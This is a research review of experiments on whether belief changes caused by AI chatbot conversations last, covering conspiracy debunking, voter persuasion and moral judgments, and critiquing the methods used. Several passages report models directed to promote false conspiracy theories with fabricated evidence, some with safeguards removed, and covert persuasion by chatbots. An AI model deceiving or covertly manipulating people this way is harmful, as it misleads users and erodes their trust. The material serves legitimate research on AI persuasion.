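The AI Security Institute's lasting effects are comparisons by assigned condition, between everyone assigned to persuasion and everyone assigned to the control conversation. Some studies also use a regression of the later belief on the immediate change, which asks whether the people who moved most during the conversation are still the furthest from where they started. If *t*₀ is the rating before the conversation, *t*₁ the rating just after it and *t*₂ the rating at recontact, the regression is

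*t*₂ − *t*₀ = *a* + *b*(*t*₁ − *t*₀) + *c* *t*₀

and *b* estimates the share of the immediate change that survives. If *b* is 1, nothing has faded, and if it is 0, nothing is left.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* used both methods and got different results. It reports two trials, one run in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the other in the week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses included 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who suspected a conspiracy. Half had a debunking dialogue with Google's Gemini, which was given a summary of the news because the events were too recent for its training data. The others read a list of facts or debated cats versus dogs with the model. Compared with the pet debate, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump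 trial and 7.5 in the Kirk trial.

Neither later survey asked about the original theory. Two months after the Trump trial, the researchers asked about a second attempt on his life. About a month after the Kirk trial, they asked about a shooting and arson attack at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan, and about general conspiracy beliefs, such as that small secret groups control world politics. The surveys therefore measured whether debunking one theory makes people more sceptical of others, and cannot show how much of the change in belief about the original theory lasted.

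In the Trump trial, the dialogue's effect carried over. Among the 270 believers who returned, those assigned to the dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people. Among the 872 people who returned in the Kirk trial, the dialogue group's suspicions about the church attack were only 0.46 points lower (interval −3.30 to 2.37). Their general conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower, which was just significant. But whether people returned depended somewhat on how they had responded to the dialogue. When the researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to returners who resembled the people who stayed away, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

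The regression gave more favourable results from the same survey. An estimated 12 per cent of the change in people's beliefs about Kirk's murder was visible in their beliefs about the church attack, and 19 per cent in their general conspiracy beliefs. Both estimates were significant and barely changed with the reweighting. The two analyses disagree partly because the comparison by condition was too imprecise to detect 12 per cent of the immediate effect, which is less than a point.

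Only the comparison by condition is causal, and it relies on random assignment and on the participants who returned in the two groups still being comparable. The regression compares people who changed a lot with people who changed little, and how much they changed was not randomly assigned. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), who developed this use of the regression in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, acknowledge that it is correlational. They argue that, because the first two ratings are only about eight minutes apart, few outside influences could affect the second rating and the one a month later but not the first. They also ran simulations of 400 scenarios, in which the regression recovered the true persistence on average. It reached significance in 85 per cent of the scenarios, against 41 per cent for the comparison by condition.

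The simulated first ratings contained no random error, though, and real ones do. Imagine that nobody changes at all, and that every rating is the person's fixed opinion plus some noise. Someone whose first rating came out too high will tend to give a lower second rating and also a lower third one, so the "immediate change" predicts the "later change" although there was no change. If the first two ratings correlate at *q*, each correlates with the later one at *r*, and all are equally spread out, the coefficient is

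*b* = *r* ÷ (1 + *q*)

If both correlations were 0.8, the regression would show 44 per cent of an effect persisting even if there had been no effect. For a later question about a different belief, with *r* at 0.3, the figure would be 17 per cent, which is close to the results of the Kirk trial. Adjusting for the first rating, as these analyses do, reduces this distortion but does not remove it. The distortion matters less when persuasion causes most of the change between the first two ratings. In the Kirk trial, however, the coefficient did not differ significantly between the dialogue and control groups. The researchers had expected this because a change may persist whatever caused it, but noise would produce the same pattern. They call the regression results merely suggestive.

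#### Voters after a month

Lin and colleagues designed the method for an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* puts the sample at over 2,300 people. Participants talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and according to Nature Asia (2025), they knew it would try to persuade them. More than a month later, 84 per cent answered again.

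The regression estimated that 34 per cent of the initial shift in candidate preference remained at follow-up, or 25 per cent if everyone who failed to return had reverted completely. The randomised comparison between conditions gave a similar estimate of 26 per cent, but this was not significantly different from zero. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, treats the remaining third as an answer to critics who suspected that the shifts were volatile. That figure comes from the regression, and the randomised comparison is too imprecise to confirm it.

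The methods' results differ more for how people said they would vote. The regression estimates are that 50 per cent of the change in intention to vote for Harris persisted, and 63 per cent of the change for Trump. By condition, the pro-Harris model had raised the probability of a Harris vote by 3.1 percentage points, and 3.0 points remained at recontact. The pro-Trump model had raised the probability of a Trump vote by 2.2 points, and 0.04 remained. The later estimates are uncertain by about 2.6 points in either direction, so chance alone could explain the difference in persistence. When immediate effects are this small, we can learn little about retention from even a large experiment without relying on the regression and its assumptions.

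### When the control group moves

An effect can also fade without anyone going back to their old belief. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, studied misconceptions about psychology, for example that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. Their 375 participants rated 16 such claims, and the experiment targeted the one that each person believed most. Some discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three rounds, others read a textbook-style passage about it, and a control group chatted with the model about something irrelevant. These are the average ratings of the participants who completed every survey:

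| | Before | Just after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Irrelevant chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

In the AI group, the persuasive effect shrank from 35.1 points to 20.3 after two months, so 58 per cent of it lasted. These figures subtract the change in the control group, where belief was down 3.7 points at first and 13.7 after two months. Without that correction, belief in the AI group was down 38.9 points at first and 34.1 after two months, which would suggest that 88 per cent of the change lasted. For the textbook passage, the same correction lowers retention from 86 per cent to 47.

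About two thirds of the AI dialogue's lost effect came from falling ratings in the control group, and only one third from a rebound among the people the AI had persuaded. Regression to the mean probably explains much of the control group's fall, because the experiment targeted the claim each person had rated highest out of 16. People asked again within a few minutes remember their first rating and stay close to it, so most of the fall appears only in later surveys. Some participants may also have looked the claim up. Since control groups can drift this far, the unchanged average in the debunked group of the GPT-4 experiment does not by itself mean that the full effect lasted.

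Corbett and Tangen have only weak evidence for their conclusion that dialogue and textbook converged by two months. They base it on the difference between the two being significant after ten days but not after two months (*p* ≈ 0.10). However, the raw gap was 9.9 points just after the session, 13.5 after ten days and 9.4 after two months, so it ended almost where it began. With their adjustment for initial belief, the final gap was 8.1 points, with an interval from about −1 to 17, so the AI's advantage may have disappeared or grown.

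### Why conspiracy beliefs seemed to hold and policy attitudes did not

The trials differ in so many ways that no comparison between them isolates a cause.

| What people were persuaded about | Trial | Time | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own conspiracy theory | GPT-4 experiment | 2 months | near 100%, debunked group alone |
| Psychology myth, AI dialogue | Corbett and Tangen | 2 months | 58% (88% in the AI group alone) |
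| Policy stance | *Levers* | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Presidential candidate | Lin and colleagues | over 1 month | 26% by condition, 34% by regression |
| Policy stance | Hackenburg and colleagues | 10 months (median) | 15% |

The difference may arise because conspiracy theories and myths are claims of fact, while a policy stance is largely an evaluation. Remembering a single fact can be enough to make someone reject a theory about the moon landings. A good argument for a higher tax is only one of many things a person thinks about taxes, and it may not come to mind two months later. The order of the table fits this explanation, since changes in both factual beliefs lasted better than changes in any political attitude. But it doesn't explain why the effect on psychology myths, which are also purely factual, shrank by two fifths. Part of the contrast between the two factual beliefs comes from how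 persistence was measured. When judged by the treated group alone, as in the GPT-4 experiment, belief in the psychology myths hardly rebounded either.

People persuaded to support a policy will also keep hearing opposing arguments in the news and from friends, whereas few people hear new arguments about Kennedy's assassination in a given month. If this explains the difference, effects on candidate preference should fade fastest, because the month after that experiment was the height of an election campaign. Candidate preference did have the lowest retention of the one-month figures, but the estimates are far too imprecise to rank. News can also shrink an effect by persuading the control group of the same thing. To test the explanation, researchers would have to ask people at recontact what they had since read or heard about the topic, or randomly expose some of them to counterarguments.

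Tailoring is a less promising explanation. Debunking dialogues start from the person's own reasons, so whatever later reminds them of the belief might also remind them of the rebuttal. In the *Levers* experiments, giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. That was the immediate effect, and a small initial gain could still matter later. But Corbett and Tangen's textbook passages were the same for everyone who held a given myth, and their effect shrank by 14 points, about as much as the personal dialogue's 15. The passages kept a smaller share of their effect only because it was smaller to begin with.

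The samples and scales also differ, which makes the results hard to compare. Conspiracy believers rated their own theory on one scale, while the British participants could hold any opinion and answered three questions about a ready-made stance. The conspiracy participants were American, and most had probably held their theory for years. Many of the British participants may have had no firm view on the policy before being asked, and opinions formed on the spot are easy to change and tend not to last. The AI in the ten-month study moved people by 12.9 points, about as much as GPT-4 moved believers in the second conspiracy experiment, so the size of the initial change doesn't explain the difference in persistence.

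The most extreme results in the table were measured after different lengths of time, which may explain some of the difference between them. No trial has yet recontacted conspiracy believers ten months after a debunking, and their doubts may also fade by then. Timing is less likely to explain the difference at shorter intervals. If policy attitudes follow the two-part curve fitted above, about 22 per cent of the effect should remain after two months. In the GPT-4 experiment, the share that remained for conspiracy beliefs was well above that, even with a generous allowance for drift and dropout. The most likely reason is that conspiracy beliefs concern matters of fact. A trial could test this by having the same people discuss a factual claim and a policy with the same model, then recontacting them about both on the same day.

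### What an average can hide

An average effect that falls from 12.9 points to 1.9 could mean that everyone kept a little of the change or that a few people kept all of it. Among 100 persuaded people, each might keep about 2 points of a 13-point change. Alternatively, 15 might keep the whole change while the other 85 return to where they started. Or four might have moved by 50 points and stayed there, while the other 96 moved by about 11 points and returned to where they started.

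Such a mixture would also explain the shape of the decay, even if no individual's beliefs followed that curve. If some changes fade within weeks and others hardly fade at all, the average drops steeply at first, then flattens once mostly durable changes are left.

There is some direct evidence that the immediate changes are this uneven. The AI dialogue in Corbett and Tangen's experiment lowered belief by an average of 39 points, and the standard deviation of the ratings rose from 10 points to 31, slightly more than if people had been spread evenly across the whole scale. The standard deviation would have stayed at 10 if everyone's belief had fallen by the same amount, so some people must have abandoned the myth almost entirely while others barely moved. After two months the standard deviation was still 30. It had also risen to 25 in the control group, so part of the later spread has nothing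 to do with the dialogue, and a standard deviation can't show whether the same people were still at the bottom of the scale.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a stance supported it immediately after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different kinds of human persuaders. Measuring the same percentage at recontact in both the persuaded and control groups would show whether the remaining 1.9-point effect comes from a few people changing sides or many people shifting slightly. Researchers can't identify which individuals were persuaded, because anyone's rating may drift, but they can estimate how many more people made large, lasting changes in the persuaded group than in the control group.

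## Whether a lasting change shows that the person thought it through

If someone still doubts a conspiracy theory two months after talking to a chatbot, we might infer that the chatbot's arguments made them think. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this kind of inference explicitly in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. Two weeks after people had discussed moral dilemmas with a chatbot, their judgments still leaned towards its moral principles, which the researchers take as a sign of "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement".

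A psychological theory called the elaboration likelihood model seems to support the view that a lasting change shows the person thought it through. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it in the 1980s to explain why people respond so differently to the same message. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message, for example by comparing them with what one already knows and looking for gaps. People with the motivation and ability to do this form attitudes based on how good the arguments are. People who are distracted or indifferent rely on cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. To find out which is happening, psychologists give some people strong arguments and others weak ones. The strength of the arguments should affect careful thinkers much more than everyone else. The model also predicts that attitudes formed by careful thinking will last longer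 than those based on cues.

This suggests an argument from persistence:

1. Attitudes formed by careful thinking last longer than attitudes formed by cues.
2. The changes that follow AI dialogue last.
3. So people thought carefully about what the AI told them.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that little else makes changes last. Oak chairs last longer than pine ones, but a chair that has survived for fifty years may still be pine if nobody sat on it. How much a lasting change tells us depends on how often careless changes last too:

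odds of careful thought, given that the change lasted = prior odds × (share of careful changes that last ÷ share of careless changes that last)

Suppose careful and careless changes are equally common, and 60 per cent of the careful ones last. If 20 per cent of the careless ones last, a lasting change is three times as likely to be careful as careless. If 50 per cent of them last, the odds are 1.2 to 1, which is close to even.

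A careless change can last for several reasons. Someone who hears the wrong date for a battle from a confident stranger may believe it for life because nobody mentions the battle again. People may also remember a conclusion long after they have forgotten the reasons for it, or repeat an earlier answer to be consistent. And a faulty comparison can make it look as though the conversation caused a lasting change when it didn't.

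The second premise, that the changes last, is also only partly true. In one study, about 40 per cent of the effect on British policy attitudes remained after one month, and in another, about 15 per cent remained after ten months. People also forget arguments they once weighed carefully, so fading doesn't show a lack of careful thought any more than persistence shows its presence.

### Two weeks after a conversation about morality

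In an experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 124 people first judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o and judged each one again. One version used deontological reasoning, which treats some acts as wrong however much good they do. The other used utilitarian reasoning, which favors the best overall outcome. Two weeks after that, the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, again on their own.

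In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a greater good, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the harm does too little good to be worth it, and both principles reject the act. The researchers used a method called process dissociation to calculate two scores from each person's answers:

utilitarian score *U* = share of acts rejected when the principles agree − share rejected when they conflict

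deontological score *D* = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − *U*)

For example, a woman who rejects nine of the ten harmful acts when the principles agree and six of ten when they conflict has *U* = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and *D* = 0.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.86. If the utilitarian chatbot persuades her to accept two more acts in the conflicting dilemmas, *U* rises to 0.5, while *D* falls only to 0.80.

The two groups started out almost identical. Straight after the conversations, they differed by *d* = 0.90 on the deontological score and *d* = 0.98 on the utilitarian one, each in the direction of the group's chatbot. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. If the answers were about equally spread out both times, then

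retention ≈ 0.53 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 59 per cent (deontological)

retention ≈ 0.73 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 74 per cent (utilitarian)

Between a quarter and two fifths of the gap between the groups had disappeared within two weeks. Random assignment lets us attribute that gap to the chatbots. The researchers describe "only slight decay" because they compared each group with its own earlier responses, and only the deontological group had moved back significantly.

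Lyu and colleagues contrast internalisation with public compliance, where people outwardly go along but privately keep their old view. Participants gave their final judgments two weeks later with no chatbot present, which counts against compliance. But they had already given a verdict on every one of these dilemmas after discussing it, and some may have remembered a few of those verdicts rather than internalised a principle. The researchers chose a two-week gap partly to limit such carry-over, and nobody is likely to remember all 20 answers after that long, but the woman in the example needs to remember only two. New dilemmas at the end would have better tested whether people had adopted a principle.

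Their second experiment provides some evidence that the change went beyond particular answers. After discussing the dilemmas, 274 Americans said how they would vote on 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never mentioned. A control group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and through these it was associated with less willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies, including abortion rights, restrictions on guns and compulsory military service. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect on any policy. People's memory of their verdicts on the dilemmas can't explain this reluctance, and careful thought about the policies doesn't explain it well, because a principle against harming people gives no obvious reason to oppose all of them. The researchers suggest that people were reluctant to share responsibility for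 any change, which psychologists call omission or status-quo bias. Since participants rated the policies in the same session, the experiment doesn't show whether their reluctance lasted.

Each chatbot moved people towards the principle it argued for. Both groups may have thought carefully, since someone who thinks hard about a one-sided case may well move towards it. But which of two opposed moral theories people came to favour depended on random assignment, and that preference was still measurable two weeks later.

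#### A smaller experiment with a hidden aim

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues recruited 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they spoke for five minutes with a chatbot, which replied in text. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their judgment without telling them. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated each act again, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

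When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 at follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at follow-up. Ratings in the control condition stayed at about 5.4. These averages cover only the 26 people who experienced both kinds of persuasion. Many participants had no low ratings for the chatbot to raise, so they could not experience both. Teng and colleagues say that the effects strengthened over the two weeks, but the differences between the second rating and the follow-up were not significant.

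A more serious problem is how the chatbot chose which way to argue. It argued for a lower rating if someone had rated an act above 5, and for a higher one if they had rated it below 5. It therefore always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean would also move them. The control acts can't show this drift because the researchers didn't separate high ratings from low ones. The control ratings started near the middle on average, so any high ratings that fell would have cancelled out low ones that rose.

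A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Without any persuasion, and if ratings are about equally spread out both times, we should expect

later rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average)

where *r* is the correlation between two ratings of the same act. Suppose that *r* is 0.75 over two weeks, which seems plausible for a snap judgment on a nine-point scale, and take the control average of 5.4. An act first rated 7.5 should then drift to

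5.4 + 0.75 × (7.5 − 5.4) ≈ 7.0

which is where the lenient group ended up. An act first rated 3.2 should drift to about 3.75, so regression would explain only about a third of the rise in the strict condition. It might also explain why the ratings moved a little further after the session, since most of this drift may appear only in a later survey, as it seems to have done in Corbett and Tangen's control group.

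Teng and colleagues reply that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean. The most direct check would be to split the control acts at 5 too and see whether the high ratings fell and the low ones rose without persuasion. With so few participants, even that comparison would be imprecise. The rise in the strict condition is better evidence for a lasting effect, but it is based on 26 people.

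The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of being influenced. They base this on participants rating the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. But people can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is arguing with them. Asking participants afterwards what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been much more informative.

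Ratings of how severely the acts should be punished didn't follow the same pattern. They shifted overall right after the conversations, but not two weeks later. By then, though, people who had heard the case for strictness did want more punishment. If participants had reconsidered how wrong the acts were, one might expect their views on punishment to change too. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality, and that judging an act and wanting to punish it are partly separate responses.

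### False claims that persuade as well as true ones

If people weigh an AI's arguments carefully, bad arguments should persuade them less than good ones. Costello and colleagues report four relevant experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a starting confidence between 25 and 75. They then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated more than nine in ten of the theories false, so the model arguing for the theory usually had the weaker case. In three of the experiments, that model was also allowed to invent evidence.

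In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost all safeguards removed, confidence fell by 12.1 points after debunking and rose by 13.6 after promotion. With OpenAI's standard version of the model, it fell by 12.9 and rose by 11.9. In neither case was the difference in size between the fall and the rise significant. The experiments had no control group that had an irrelevant conversation, but drift alone couldn't have moved two randomly assigned groups so far apart.

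Participants thought somewhat better of the misleading model than of the debunking model. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking model. They also felt that it gave them more new information (6.2 compared with 5.1 out of 10) and found it more collaborative. Trust in AI rose slightly more after conversations with the misleading model. The researchers suggest that this model seemed friendlier because it supported an idea that people already found partly credible. One pooled analysis in the same paper puts the debunking model ahead on these evaluations, but that contradicts both the separate results and the paper's discussion of them, so its sign may be reversed.

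The participants may still have been thinking. Someone who reasons carefully from invented evidence can reach a false conclusion, and nobody can check a dozen claims during a five-minute chat. But the participants' thinking didn't keep them from being misled, and a belief based on fabricated evidence may well feel as considered as one based on facts.

#### When the model has to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, while the effect of promotion fell by roughly two thirds, to 4.6 points. In 15 per cent of the promotion conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, the effect was only 64 per cent of that with the standard model.

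People must respond to the quality of the evidence to some extent, since a model that can't invent evidence for a false theory has less to offer and persuades less. But the drop in persuasion didn't require participants to notice any falsehoods, because the instruction changed what they heard. A model can also mislead people without false claims, by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. In the most accurate quarter of promotion conversations with the two models that were free to invent evidence, confidence still rose by about 11 points.

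The fourth experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards:

| Model | Change after promotion | Change after debunking | False claims in promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 89% |

Claude raised confidence the most and made the smallest share of false claims, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that accuracy helps. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories when it was supposed to promote them, and confidence fell by 14 points.

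#### Where the truth had an advantage

Costello and colleagues did find some differences that favour accurate beliefs. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people shifted their belief by at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7 per cent after promotion. So debunking was better at really changing people's minds, while promotion more often led them to think a theory might have some truth in it.

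A larger difference appeared when participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Promotion had much less effect, even with the models that had raised people's confidence by around 20 points. Claude and Grok each raised the share of supportive posters by about 9 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Perhaps people weren't sure enough of their new beliefs to repeat them in public, or they feared embarrassment. The researchers favour an explanation like the second, since earlier work has found that sharing false content can damage a person's reputation.

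#### Why nobody knows how long such beliefs last

Leaving people with a false belief that an AI had just strengthened would have been unethical, so the researchers told everyone in the promotion groups that the AI might have misled them. Participants then had a second conversation, in which another model rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered confidence in the false belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard model, confidence ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

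This is good for the participants, but it leaves a gap in the evidence on persistence. Debunking dialogues have a two-month follow-up. Dialogues that promote false beliefs have none, and can't have one as long as researchers must correct those beliefs within the hour. If uncorrected false beliefs lasted as long as accurate ones, persistence would be almost useless as a sign of careful thought. The quick reversal doesn't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction, because a belief that people drop when they learn they were deceived might otherwise have lasted for years.

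#### What people noticed in political conversations

The nearest thing to evidence on misleading claims and lasting effects comes from the AI Security Institute's experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in the conversations and found that the average number of claims predicted 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims predicted 75 per cent. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05).

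These are correlations, since nobody randomly varied how accurate the persuaders were. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds compelling, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is a cue in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, and the other two are compatible with people thinking about what they read.

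Costello and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that sheer volume impresses people. In one version of the debunking dialogue in *Just the Facts*, the AI kept its replies short, which halved the number of words and cut the number of claims by about a third, but the effect was not detectably weaker. The cut in claims was fairly small, though, and the AI still made nearly 18 per conversation. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, limiting the AI to human speed and message length cut its claims from about 37 to 12, and the effect dropped by 4.2 points.

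Hackenburg and colleagues also apply the first premise of the argument from persistence to their own results. The AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to find objections than the slower human messages did. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster, but the results didn't show this. This is a sensible use of the theory because it compares two kinds of persuasion over the same period, but the estimates of the remaining effects are too imprecise to rule out that the AI's faded faster. It would be more informative to test whether conversations full of inaccurate claims had less of an effect left after ten months than accurate ones.

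### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested whether everyday chatbots could gradually change people's opinions without their noticing. In this field experiment with 3,160 people, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

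Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The smaller effect may well be noise, because a simple comparison of two groups would have a standard error of about 0.04 if the three groups were about equal in size. Even at the top of the resulting margin of error, about 0.12, hidden persuasion would have had only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

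The experiment is compatible with the idea that people change their minds when they can see an argument and think about it, and are hard to persuade without their knowledge, but the groups differed in more than secrecy. People seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so many participants in the hidden group may have heard few arguments or none, whereas everyone assigned to the open conversation was supposed to hear a series of them. The open conversation also came at the end, while arguments from the first weeks of hidden persuasion had more time to fade. Judging by the earlier follow-ups on policy attitudes, more than half of their effect could have disappeared within a month.

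Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a long political argument. That seems right for chatbots that wait for a subject to come up, and it makes Teng and colleagues' warning about undetected changes to people's values look less urgent. Participants in their experiment came to the laboratory to talk to the chatbot, which had five uninterrupted minutes on each act. But Kalla's result concerns how often and how openly people encounter persuasion, not whether those who do have the conversation think it through.

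### What persistence rules out

A lasting difference between randomly assigned groups is strong evidence against some explanations of the original change. Participants who click through a survey without reading add random noise, which should not favour one group. Momentary compliance is also unlikely, because few people would still be giving an obliging answer ten months later. Lyu and colleagues reject compliance on similar grounds, although their follow-up was much shorter, at two weeks, and their participants answered the same questions again.

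This reasoning applies only to the part of the effect that lasted. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained. The other 11 may partly reflect politeness, careless answers, and arguments that people took seriously and then forgot, and the later survey can't separate them.

A lasting change in belief also doesn't show how the person arrived at it. One person may have compared the AI's case with what she knew and found it better. Another may remember a striking statistic that he never checked, and a third may remember only that he changed his mind. All three would give the same rating ten months later. The elaboration likelihood model gives some reason to expect that people whose new views lasted are more likely to have weighed the case, as the first person did, than people whose new views faded, but no trial has measured how much more likely. If the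 statistic was false and nobody has corrected it since, the second person's belief could easily outlast the first's.

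## What it means to stand by a changed belief

If a lasting change in belief doesn't show how someone came to it, we can also ask them whether they stand by it, though people can mean quite different things by "yes".

Anna, a hypothetical participant, isn't sure whether more than one gunman shot at President Kennedy, so she rates the claim at 50 out of 100. A chatbot argues for ten minutes that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, and her rating falls to 20. Ten months later, she might stand by the change in any of four ways.

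She may simply still hold the belief. When a researcher shows her the same claim, she rates it 20 again. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only whether people still held their changed views, by asking them to re-rate policy stances up to ten months after the conversation.

Anna may defend her changed belief. At dinner her brother says the shots came from the grassy knoll, and she argues with him. Arguing takes more than rating her belief on a scale, because she has to remember some reasons or think of new ones. It also depends on her temperament, since some people avoid arguing about things they are sure of and others will defend anything they have once said aloud.

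Anna may affirm her changed belief after reconsidering it. She sets aside an evening, reads the best case she can find for a second gunman and the best case against, and again concludes that Oswald acted alone. This is a harder test than the dinner or the survey because she could have come to a different conclusion.

Standing by the belief could also mean approving of how she came to hold it. If she read the chatbot's instructions and found that they required it to lower her rating whatever she said, she might be glad that it corrected her, or she might feel used. She could resent the chatbot and still think Oswald acted alone, or she could believe in a second gunman again and have no complaint about the conversation.

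### Why a yes means less for a belief than for a desire

The idea that approval on reflection shows which attitudes are really a person's own owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who applied it to desires. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. An example of the second kind, from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout, is wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Someone has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

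Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that "a force other than his own" moves him (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same two conflicting desires about the drug but no preference about which one he acts on.

An addict may crave a drug as much as he did a year ago and still say he doesn't stand by the craving. So when we ask him whether he stands by it, we learn something beyond whether it has lasted.

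It is much harder to disown a belief in this way. Anna can hardly think that Oswald acted alone and also reject that belief as mistaken, because rejecting it would mean thinking he had help. She can wish she didn't believe it, perhaps because she misses the friends who shared her old suspicions. But that wish gives her no reason to doubt the belief, and it doesn't make the belief alien to her in the way the addict's wish makes his craving alien to him.

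The philosopher Gareth Evans made an observation about how people answer questions about their own beliefs that helps explain the difference. If someone asked him whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would have to attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if the question were whether there will be one (quoted in Gertler 2011, *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*). Philosophers call this transparency, because people look through the belief to the world. Richard Moran bases it on our responsibility for our beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*. He argues that we couldn't think rationally without assuming that our reasons shape our attitudes, so we are entitled to find out what we believe by considering the reasons.

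Alex Byrne turns the procedure into a rule of inference:

*p*, therefore I believe that *p*

Following this rule always leads to a true conclusion, even though plenty of things are true without my believing them. Anyone who reasons from *p* already believes *p*, so the conclusion that they believe it is true even if they have no good grounds for *p*.

That makes Anna's answer uninformative about how she came to her belief. She considers whether Oswald acted alone, judges that he did, and reports that she believes it. She would go through the same steps if the chatbot had talked her into it with nonsense. Suppose that, among people who still hold a belief, 98 per cent of those who reasoned their way to it would affirm it when asked, as would 96 per cent of those whom the chatbot had merely steered. Once we know that Anna still holds the belief, her yes multiplies the odds that she reasoned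 her way to it by only 0.98 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.02.

Some philosophers doubt that self-knowledge works this way. Peter Carruthers thinks we learn our own beliefs much as we learn other people's, by interpreting what we notice ourselves thinking and feeling. If he is right, Anna could misread herself and affirm a belief she doesn't have. Her saying yes would then be weaker evidence that the belief had lasted, and no better evidence that she had reflected on it.

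#### What an argument or an evening of reading adds

Anna can come across something she hadn't considered, either at dinner or during her evening of reading. Nishi Shah and David Velleman raise this as a problem for transparency, because considering whether something is true may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. If Anna reads both sides and reaches the same conclusion, a researcher learns that her belief survived the evidence she read that evening, but not how she formed it ten months earlier. The reasons she gives her brother aren't a reliable record of that either. People often confabulate reasons for their attitudes, sincerely giving reasons that had nothing to do with how they formed them.

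People can be confident in a belief and later reject it, as one participant did in the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories. This person was initially unsure whether the government spreads chemtrails to control people's behaviour, rating the claim at 49. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o argued for the claim with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after the corrective conversation. Between the two conversations, this person would surely have endorsed the belief.

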